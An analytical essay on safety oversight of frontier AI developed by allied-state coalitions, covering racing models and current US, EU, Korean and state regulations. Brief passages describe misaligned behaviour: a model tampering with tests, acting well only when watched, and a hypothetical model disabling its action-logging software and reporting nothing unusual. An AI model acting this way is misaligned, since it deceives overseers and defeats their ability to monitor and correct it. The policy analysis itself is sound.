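# Safety and alignment oversight inside a coalition frontier AI effort

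## Coalition AI efforts and what safety oversight must do

In a coalition AI effort, several allied states jointly run, fund or coordinate the development of frontier artificial intelligence, partly to stay ahead of rivals. "Frontier" means at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached, and the rival in most proposals is China. Supporters want to share the cost, since the largest computing projects may soon strain even the biggest companies, and to give more than one democracy a say over a very powerful technology. Some also expect a coalition to be safer than the alternatives because allies who are well ahead would have no need to rush.

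That last expectation depends on oversight, meaning arrangements that let someone other than the developer examine a model and, if necessary, stop work on it. Nobody has yet tried this inside a coalition. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) said he knew of no frontier AI effort under an international organisation or, as far as the public can tell, under a national government. No joint project among allies had become public by December 2026 either.

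### Three forms

The most centralised form is a joint project, in which several governments oversee a single development programme. The philosopher William MacAskill sketches one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he labels a work in progress. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium through which the United States and other countries built a satellite network from the 1960s on. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip supply chain depends on. They would hire one or more companies to build the models and agree not to train frontier models outside the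 project without its approval. The United States would hold most of the votes, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, prefers a US-led public-private partnership with allies. His closest analogy is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay in and receive tiered access while a private contractor builds the aircraft. The US government would make the decisions and notify or consult its allies, whose main leverage would be their freedom to leave.

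In the third form, companies develop frontier models separately, with no common project. Each company follows the rules of the state where it is based, and the allied states coordinate those rules as far as they can agree. This form is closest to present practice. Bostrom, who wants AI companies to stay private but open to investors from around the world, thinks the status quo already roughly matches his version of it. The host government can block a product or shut down the development of more advanced models until a company meets its standards. Other governments have weaker tools, such as buying shares, setting conditions for access to their markets or, as a last resort, seizing data centres in their territory.

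Belfield ranks an allied project as safer than a national or private one, but less feasible than either. The ranking is his own judgement, not a measurement, and he acknowledges that the field has no consensus. He defines a "safe" project as one that does not deploy advanced AI until someone has rigorously tested it and shown it to be safe and aligned. This definition focuses on deployment, but some of the danger arises before then.

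### How a frontier model comes into being

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text, code and other data through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's weights, its internal numbers, until it predicts well what comes next in the data. This takes months and a large share of a company's computing power. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge, but its behaviour is still largely unsettled. To shape that behaviour, developers train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or a human rater rewards success. Many of those tasks now involve tools, so the model may be writing and running software well before it is finished. The training run includes all of this computation.

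In the third stage, internal deployment, company staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Release to customers comes last, and some models are never released.

A model can do harm at each of the earlier stages. Its weights are a file that a thief could copy before launch. When Belfield wrote, no company met even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop a criminal gang. He also points out that people often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even deployed. Internal deployment then gives a barely understood system access to the company's code and computers. If the model helps with AI research, its faults may carry over into the next model.

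Safety researchers worry most about misalignment, a gap between the aims a model pursues and the aims its developers intended. It can arise because training rewards whatever the scoring procedure detects, which is only a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. A model might also behave well when it detects signs of a test and differently elsewhere, in which case a clean test result would be weak evidence that the model is aligned.

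Misuse, in which a person intentionally directs an obedient model to cause harm, is a separate problem from loss of control. MacAskill's draft treaty addresses both in its definition of "safe". The definition requires that models be unable to help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans, such as developing new bioweapons. For loss of control, it requires only that developers have tested their models extensively to minimise the risk. It sets no level of remaining risk at which a model would fail, so somebody would have to set one later, probably during an argument about a particular model.

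### The jobs of oversight

Someone has to set the rule, examine the model, judge the evidence, order a halt to a training run or a model's use, and enforce that order. A hypothetical case helps show how each of these tasks can go wrong.

A company in the coalition's largest member state finishes pre-training a model in March and later training in May. In June it gives the model to two thousand of its own engineers. One of them notices that in a few long coding jobs the model switched off the software that was recording its actions, finished the work, and reported nothing unusual. The coalition's overseers see the records within three days and order the company to stop all use of the model and all further training on it, and the company complies. In this case oversight works at the third stage, before any customer has used the model.

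The rule might not have covered what happened in June. Belfield proposes requiring approval before a large training run starts and again before deployment. If "deployment" there means public release, the company already had the first approval and did not yet need the second. A rule based on the size of the computation has a similar gap. MacAskill's treaty requires approval for runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. Such a threshold helps overseers identify which runs deserve attention, and Belfield defends thresholds for that reason, as a proxy for risks that nobody can yet measure. But it does not cover what a model does to a logging program some weeks after the run has ended.

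Even if the rule is a good one, the overseers may have examined the wrong thing. They might have tested the model in April, before the last round of reinforcement learning, and the behaviour appeared afterwards. Or they might have used the same interface that customers will get, with no view of the company's internal records. Belfield expects independent testers to need structured access to the model and possibly its weights, which is a lot for a company to hand over, especially if the testers work for a foreign government. It is also possible that the engineer's manager files the episode as a software bug and nobody outside the company hears of it.

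Someone must then judge the evidence. The company's scientists say that the recording software was slowing the job down, and that the model removed it as it would have removed any other obstacle. The overseers' scientists suspect concealment. A handful of coding jobs is consistent with both explanations, so the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Belfield would put it on the developer, at least before a run, by requiring a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step in question is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to produce them. Without such a requirement at the internal stage, uncertainty favours carrying on.

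The official who is convinced may also lack the power to act. The law might let her block the model's sale but not cover its use inside the company. Or the power might belong to a minister who has promised the legislature that the model will be ready by autumn. In a coalition, she may work for one government while another has the power to halt the model.

Finally, an order to stop a model may change very little. The company might stop it at home while a copy keeps running at a subsidiary abroad, or obey in full while a competitor in another member state continues with something similar. Bostrom concedes that when several companies compete and one withholds a product it thinks harmful, another may supply it instead. Belfield describes a way to catch secret training runs, in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips and a chip that is busy with something else answers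 late. By design, the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, not what it is doing. The method would therefore help detect activity in a data centre that should be idle, but not a model that had been ordered to stop and was still running among thousands of permitted jobs.

### Where things stand

Most of the leading developers among the allies are American, and so is most of the computing power. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. By its count for October 2025, the United States had more than thirteen times the capacity of the other six G7 countries together. These figures measure hardware, not developers, but they show where a frontier training run is likely to take place. The paper concludes that middle-sized economies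 should build a joint project without the United States. The closest step so far is a pledge that six European leaders and eight companies signed in Paris in early December 2026. According to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*, the French developer Mistral and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML agreed to build computing infrastructure for training advanced models in Europe. This is a company venture with political backing rather than a programme that states run together.

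For now, a halt on a frontier model built among the allies would usually be an American order or need American consent. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its two newest models. According to the company, the department's concern was security, as it feared that the models could be compromised and fall into the wrong hands. The host state can therefore stop the use of a model when it wants to, and under the terms of this order the citizens of allied states lost access along with other foreign nationals.

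Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, is the grouping that most resembles a coalition effort. It began in December 2025 and had 24 members by June 2026. The founding text, in the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, lists frontier foundation models among the fields in which members might form partnerships. It also calls trustworthy systems essential to security and prosperity, but imposes no related duty. At the June summit, 35 countries signed another text, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "pro-innovation regulation" and an environment where builders can test, deploy and scale AI, and also contains no safety requirement.

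On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia, signed the San Francisco Declaration. VOA (2026) described it as a security framework for supply chains, aimed at theft, smuggling and attacks on infrastructure. The full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), supports that description and uses the term "super intelligence", the current US government's name for AI. The signatories define two things to protect, sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and affirm that protecting them is a shared endeavour. A frontier model could well count as a sensitive technology, which would make it something to guard from thieves and hostile buyers. The declaration contains little that a signatory could breach, even on theft, and it does not require anyone to test a model, show that it is aligned,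 report an accident or stop a training run.

Two phrases might give Pax Silica a basis for safety oversight. The definition of sensitive technologies includes those whose "misuse" could pose significant risks, and one of five proposed working groups would deal with "SI security and resilience". Officials at the signing discussed what the groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The allies test models together through government AI institutes, but they do so outside Pax Silica.

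### Whether a lead would buy caution

The safety case for a coalition is that allies could pool money and chips to run training three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and so move decisively ahead. MacAskill wants that lead so that the project can go slowly at the crucial points, above all during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up AI research itself. He thinks even the ability to pause for a few months then could be hugely valuable. He expects the larger runs to bring AGI sooner and would gladly accept that in exchange for more control. Belfield agrees that a clear lead would relieve the pressure to race. He also argues that, with or without a lead, a project with several governments and investors has to produce and share evidence, because the partners want to know what they are paying for. A single leader is then less likely to take a very risky decision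 alone.

The opposing view is that a lead makes caution possible but doesn't make members want it. States that joined a bloc to win will be inclined to count every month of delay as a loss, and an official who proposes a halt would be asking them to give up some of the lead they joined to gain. Many public statements from 2026 support this view. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary who runs Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction. In New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, a US official sums up the policy as "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation". At the Paris signing, President Macron said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate, and that they could win this race and intended to.

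Speeches at a trade summit are weak evidence of how the same people would respond to an alarming test result. Helberg also spoke that day of releasing the most advanced models carefully and deliberately, so that friends and partners did not come under attack. He was talking about cyber security, which he and his colleagues clearly take seriously. It is much less clear that he was also talking about misalignment. MacAskill and Belfield, by contrast, describe projects that do not exist, and their designs largely assume a desire for safety. The order of events in MacAskill's plan is also awkward, because it commits to acceleration first and leaves slowing down as an option for later.

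Both sides tend to assume that the members would know how far ahead they were. Belfield himself notes that secrecy fed American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, which encouraged arms racing. A coalition that guards its own work closely and can see little of China's might have a comfortable lead without believing it. One drawback of an allied project, according to MacAskill, is that China would be less likely to join it than a United Nations project, and China's absence could itself lead to racing. Economists and game theorists have used formal models to try to work out how much of its lead a front-runner would trade for safety, and how that changes as the rival gets closer.

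## How racing changes the level of safety a developer chooses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later papers often return to. In it, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI, and each can get there sooner by skimping on precautions. The model leaves out almost everything else, which is why it yields a definite result for how much a lead increases safety.

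Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival, from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster. Real governments might come close to an enmity of 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who find falling behind unacceptable could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

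### How much safety a lead can hold

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader works at safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − D. It would then win, and succeed with a probability of about s − D. If it holds back, the leader wins and the runner-up gets (1 − e)s. It therefore undercuts whenever

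s − D > (1 − e)s,

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can hold its safety at D/e and no higher, or at 1 if D/e comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same expression. They describe a ratchet in which each team shaves a little off its precautions in reply to the others, until nobody gains by shaving off more.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%. This is the simplest safety argument for a coalition. But suppose that forming the coalition also convinces the rival that defeat would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity then rises to 1, and even with the doubled lead, safety falls back to 0.4 and the risk returns to 60%.

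The e in this formula is the pursuer's enmity, so a coalition that considers itself benign is no safer unless the government chasing it agrees. MacAskill's plan for a joint project, published by Forethought, seems to account for this. Countries that stay out of the project but stop training frontier models would receive cheap, restricted access to its models, a share of its equity and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms should lower enmity. Countries that continue training would lose AI-related trade, and if China were among them, the plan would raise enmity where it matters most.

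A lead in this model is an amount of capability, but it can also be understood as time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a framework from Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk. In it, safety research extends the range of capability that a developer can handle safely, while general AI research increases the capability the developer actually has. The danger begins when that capability exceeds the safe range. A developer with time to spare can stop at that point and let safety research catch up. A racing developer passes through each level of capability faster, so its researchers have less time to study models at that level. The paper presents this as an argument against racing, but it is also the best reason for wanting a lead, provided that the leader does stop.

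### Number of teams and what they know

When Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk, they draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model.

More teams usually increase the risk. If everyone's capability is public, the average gap between the best two teams is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams, so the leader tends to have a smaller lead when there are more teams. For μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the calculated risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

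The risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, a result the paper describes as surprising. With two teams, μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the model gives a risk of zero when no capabilities are known, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when all capabilities are public. Two teams that learn they are equally capable have a strong incentive to race hard. When enmity and μ are both low, the risk can be lower with public capabilities than when each team knows only its own.

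### Two races at once

A coalition whose members are home to several AI companies is in two races, one among its own labs and one against the outside rival. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between all teams, though they mention unequal enmities as a possible refinement. Their derivation extends easily to that case. The leader has to deter every pursuer, so the smallest value of D/e among them sets the leader's safety level.

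Suppose lab A leads lab B, in another member state, by 0.1 and a foreign rival by 0.4. B is a commercial competitor with an enmity of 0.5, and the rival's enmity is 1. A could keep its safety at 0.4 if the rival were its only competitor, but competition from B, an allied lab, lowers it to 0.2, so the risk is 80%. Doubling A's lead over the rival would not reduce the risk while B is still 0.1 behind. Merging A and B would reduce it to 60%, or lower if the merged lab is stronger than A was. B could also buy a large stake in A, and if that reduced its enmity to 0.1, it would no longer constrain A's safety.

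MacAskill's project, with its ban on outside frontier training, is a merger in this sense, and he thinks the resulting monopoly could reduce racing. But if the project hired several companies and gave the next contract to whichever finished first, racing would start again inside it.

Coordination between separate companies leaves both races in place unless their agreement covers speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) roughly quantifies the inner race. It models three labs during the period in which AI takes over AI research. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

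| Arrangement in Gan's model | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common limit on research, delay of at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Common limit on research, no cap on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The fourth row is probably closest to what a coalition could do with a lead of about a year. It is a large improvement on racing, but it requires every lab to slow down. If only one of the three adopts the slowest pace, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls to 57%.

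I would not put much weight on the percentages. Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, then chose the strength of the commercial contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common limit lowers it to 3.8%. The limit lowers the risk in both cases, which counts against agreements that cover only safety practices. One example is the voluntary accord on controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow anyone down.

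Labs could coordinate without merging or setting a speed limit by publishing their capability findings immediately. Gan shows that if every lab did this, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common limit. Allies could try pooling findings among themselves, but they would have to share everything without delay and keep all of it from the outside rival, which Gan's model does not include.

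### Safety gains that developers spend on speed

In the 2013 model, a team can become safer only by giving up progress. In practice, safety research also improves, which makes any given speed of development less dangerous. Developers may respond by going faster, as drivers might with better brakes.

Gan calculates that if safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Over the range of improvements in the paper, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Most of the benefit remains, so this is not a reason to avoid sharing safety research, but a coalition that estimates the benefit from laboratory results alone will overestimate it.

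Labs respond the same way when they are required to do more safety work. When each of the three labs has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they put all the rest into capability research, and the risk is still 54%. Adding a common limit on research lowers the risk to 4%.

Pooling money may have a similar effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk, which again favours merging. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes disaster more or less likely depends on the size of the market. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In this model, the larger training runs that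 MacAskill wants would therefore bring AGI sooner, with an uncertain effect on safety.

### When developers can respond to each other

Each team in the 2013 model makes a single choice, but real developers watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms stay below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, the danger depends on how far that firm is above it.

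If the danger is small compared with the profits from advancing, both firms race. If it is large, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these extremes, both racing and restraint are possible, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival races regardless earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. If it expected the follower to slow down after catching up, it would earn more by slowing down.

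In the restrained outcome, the leader slows down or stops until the follower catches up, and from then on both advance only as fast as safety allows. This is awkward for a coalition built to stay ahead, because its members might well refuse to give up the lead. A lead doesn't guarantee a pause in this model either. If safety lags too far behind, waiting would mean so much lost growth and continued danger that the leader prefers to keep racing.

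Fudenberg and Koh also come close to reversing the 2013 result on information. Outsiders cannot see a developer's internal models, so a firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, the longer this delay lasts, the harder it is to sustain restraint. When teams choose only once, learning that a rival is close only makes a team race harder. If firms can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets each make its restraint conditional on the other's. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that information increases competition among states that discover they are close and reduces it among those that discover they are far apart.

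Without trust, firms may keep racing even if each can see when the other stops. In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), each firm suspects that the other might never stop. If that suspicion is strong, both race until disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection of a rival's stopping can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

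A coalition could use its lead to bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares some of its technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, this works only if the gap between them is medium-sized. A coalition that pulled very far ahead could lose the chance of such a deal, an effect the formula D/e does not capture. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is more reassuring about a large lead. In its model, a weak laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, and the same is true of a stronger laggard if the two sides are only moderately hostile.

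### Four assumptions

In the 2013 model, the race has one winner and ends when somebody wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead two states to accept a moratorium, makes the same assumption and leaves races that continue after a win to future work. Developers have less reason to gamble if second place is still worth something, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage is more likely to decide them. But a race without a single winner also gives the other teams a chance to cause the disaster. In Gan's model, a careful coalition that finishes first would still face the risk from every lab behind it, while in the 2013 model it is safe.

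Nobody can yet measure a lead with any confidence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a global halt, list how to measure the American lead among many open research questions. A coalition that is 0.4 ahead but believes it is 0.2 ahead will choose only half the safety its lead allows. There is some behavioural evidence that feeling behind affects how safely people act. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more readily when they were trailing, and they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. The game was stylised, so it shows a tendency in people rather than how a government would behave.

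Safety work does not always slow a developer down. A contributor to *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested that teams will want at least some kinds of safety because an AI needs them to work in the real world. That seems right for a coding model that ignores its instructions, since few customers would buy it. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well only when someone is checking. Developers would then have a commercial reason to fix the faults that customers notice, but racing would weaken their precautions against the rest.

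For a coalition, the most important assumption in the 2013 model is that a team gains nothing by finishing earlier than it has to, so it spends its whole lead on safety. Real developers have other uses for a lead. In Gan's model, racing labs accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger over the whole period, by at least 0.083. That threshold is 33 times what the labs would require if they decided together, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the commercial prize. Governments might want military advantage or prestige instead. Suppose a coalition in the 2013 model has a lead of 0.4 and its rival has an enmity of 0.5. If the coalition uses half of its lead to finish sooner, its safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%, the same as if it had started with a lead of only 0.2.

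## What coalition members require of frontier developers today

Rules can make a developer use part of its lead for safety when it would rather use all of it for speed. The likely members of a coalition have very different rules. The European Union, South Korea and California impose binding duties on developers of the largest models, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, where the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. The United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have no frontier AI statute that carries a fine.

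### US federal policy

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023, required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report the run to the US government, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Belfield (2024) suggested that such reporting rules could eventually grow into a requirement for a regulator to approve particular frontier runs in advance. The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's database entry, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

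The White House's current order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), is mainly about hacking. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

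In principle, a test of what a model can do is a better trigger than a count of operations. But this test measures only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that hid its aims from its developers and was mediocre at hacking. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer only two days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step.

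At the White House in August, officials and the companies discussed how the review would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the resulting rules and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Allied governments would also struggle to match the rules unless Washington shared them privately.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commit each company to four layers of control:

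- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

This promise is broader than anything in the June order because it mentions alignment and starts during training. Its weakness is the audit. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would benefit from a stricter clause, but the wording supports her. The auditor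 assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass an honest audit if they worked as it intended.

### California and New York

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It also leaves much to the company, but it makes the company's promises enforceable. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

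A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The framework must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights.

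The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework, failing to report an incident, or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. The developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's law also assigns supervision to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the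 department will have broad power to make further rules, so New York could become stricter without a new statute. Large developers will share the cost of administering the disclosure duties.

### Europe, Asia and the other allies

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the EU threshold. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, keep the model secure, and test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

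One way to comply is to sign the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model before release. They also agree to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as for a model shown to be similar to one already found safe. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must still meet their duties under the Act.

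South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its implementing decree sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. The largest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any.

Japan's 2025 AI law calls for companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Canada's proposed AI statute lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and the country's code for developers of advanced systems is voluntary.

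| Regime | Trigger | Main demands | Who checks | Maximum fine | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice, testing, risk reduction, security | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Published framework, transparency report, summaries of internal risk | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
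| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same documents, plus a disclosure statement | Financial services department and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Risk assessment, results to the ministry | Science ministry | 30 million won | January 2026 |
| US order of June 2026 | Classified cyber threshold | Optional government access before release | NSA and other agencies | None | June 2026 |
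| White House Accord | Signature | Internal controls, external audit, board committee | An external auditor or evaluator for each company | None | September 2026 |

The New York fine amounts come from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, which also lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

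### One model under all of these rules

Suppose a company in California with revenue above $500 million begins training a model in February 2027. It plans to use 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the American threshold and thirty times the European one, and to sell the model in all of these markets. It has signed the White House Accord and the European code.

**Before training**, the company needs no permission. California requires it to have its framework in place, but not to announce the run. New York requires a disclosure statement if the company will develop, deploy or operate the model there. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership. It would not describe what the model might do. The EU comes closest to requiring advance warning, since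 a company that has set aside enough chips for 3 × 10²⁶ operations already knows it will pass the 10²⁵ threshold. The federal government requires nothing, though the company may ask whether a model under development counts as covered. The accord commits the company to monitoring the model's alignment during training.

**Before internal deployment**, the company still needs no approval. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by the company's own engineers doesn't count. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If it gives the model to its engineers the day after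 filing a summary, the next summary could be three months away.

In the earlier hypothetical case, a model switched off the software recording its work. If the company had promised in its framework to suspend any model that did this, continuing to use the model would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If it had promised only that a senior manager would review the episode, it could comply by holding the review and keep using the model. The EU's duties apply to models placed on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model still used only inside an American company, although companies that sign the code commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life.

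**Before release**, or on launch day at the latest, California and New York require a transparency report that summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A company can comply even if no outside evaluators took part. The EU requires the tests and risk reduction described above, and under the code the company sends its report to the AI Office before launch. South Korea expects the results of the risk assessment. If the NSA has designated the model as covered, the company may offer the federal government early access to it.

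None of these regimes requires an official to approve the model at any of the three moments. The company decides each time whether to go ahead, though some governments can intervene once they see a problem.

### What the differences mean for a coalition

The California and New York laws are binding but may demand little, because they require companies to keep their promises but let them choose what to promise. A company that writes a vaguer framework is therefore less exposed to enforcement by the Attorney General. The European code likewise lets signatories define the level of risk they will accept. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe the size of a disaster but don't limit its likelihood, so two companies could both comply while one accepted ten times the risk of the other.

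Current rules require the most evidence at release, which suits a market for finished products better than a coalition. Allies may hope to use a lead to slow down at dangerous points, but many of those points will come during training or internal use.

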